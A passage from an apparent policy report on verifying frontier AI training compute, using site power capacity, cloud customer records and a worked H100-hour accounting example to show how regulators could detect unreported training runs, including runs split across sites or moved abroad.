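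Breaking developer rules can also be expensive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Penalties that size would matter little to the largest developers but could ruin a small one, which is a reason to have tiers based on revenue.

### Linking site capacity to customer records

A combined system would have each firm report what it is best placed to know. The site operator would list the halls and their power capacity, and the chip owner would list the chips and the hours each large customer had access to them. The developer would report its training runs and the sites it used. A regulator could match the reports using a permanent code for each site and dated records of its occupants.

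At the invented site, the three AI halls contain 41,250 H100s. In a 30-day month, that makes 29.7 million H100e-hours available. The cloud company's report might account for them like this:

| Use | H100e-hours |
|---|---|
| AI developer | 19.8 million |
| Other customers | 7.0 million |
| Not rented | 1.9 million |
| Unexplained | 1.0 million |
| Total capacity | 29.7 million |

At 40% of peak speed, the unexplained hours could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A gap of that size would have to last almost three years to hide a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶, but only about three and a half months to hide one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The regulator could therefore tolerate small errors under California's threshold but would need to be stricter under the EU's.

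The submeters help check the capacity. The halls should draw no more than about 60 MW of IT power, so a reading of 70 MW would mean they contained more or different hardware than the company had reported. A low reading could just mean some chips were idle.

Adding up records from several sites solves the problem of a training run divided among them. If the developer has 27,500 H100s at each of three sites, it gets 59.4 million H100e-hours a month, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% of peak speed. A reported run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would fit within that total. If the developer reported no training at all, the total would justify asking why, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because the chips might have been serving users. Finding out would require examining the developer's job records. SAFE's government evaluators could do this from inside the company, while FRONTIER and MONITOR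 would rely on independent organizations.

Matching sites to customers would cover only the sites that had to report. Epoch AI's list includes two large data centers in Johor, Malaysia. If a US developer moved a third of a training run there, the US site records would show only the other two thirds. The developer would still have to count the whole run, but the regulator would need Malaysia's cooperation, or access to the developer's own records, to check the missing third.
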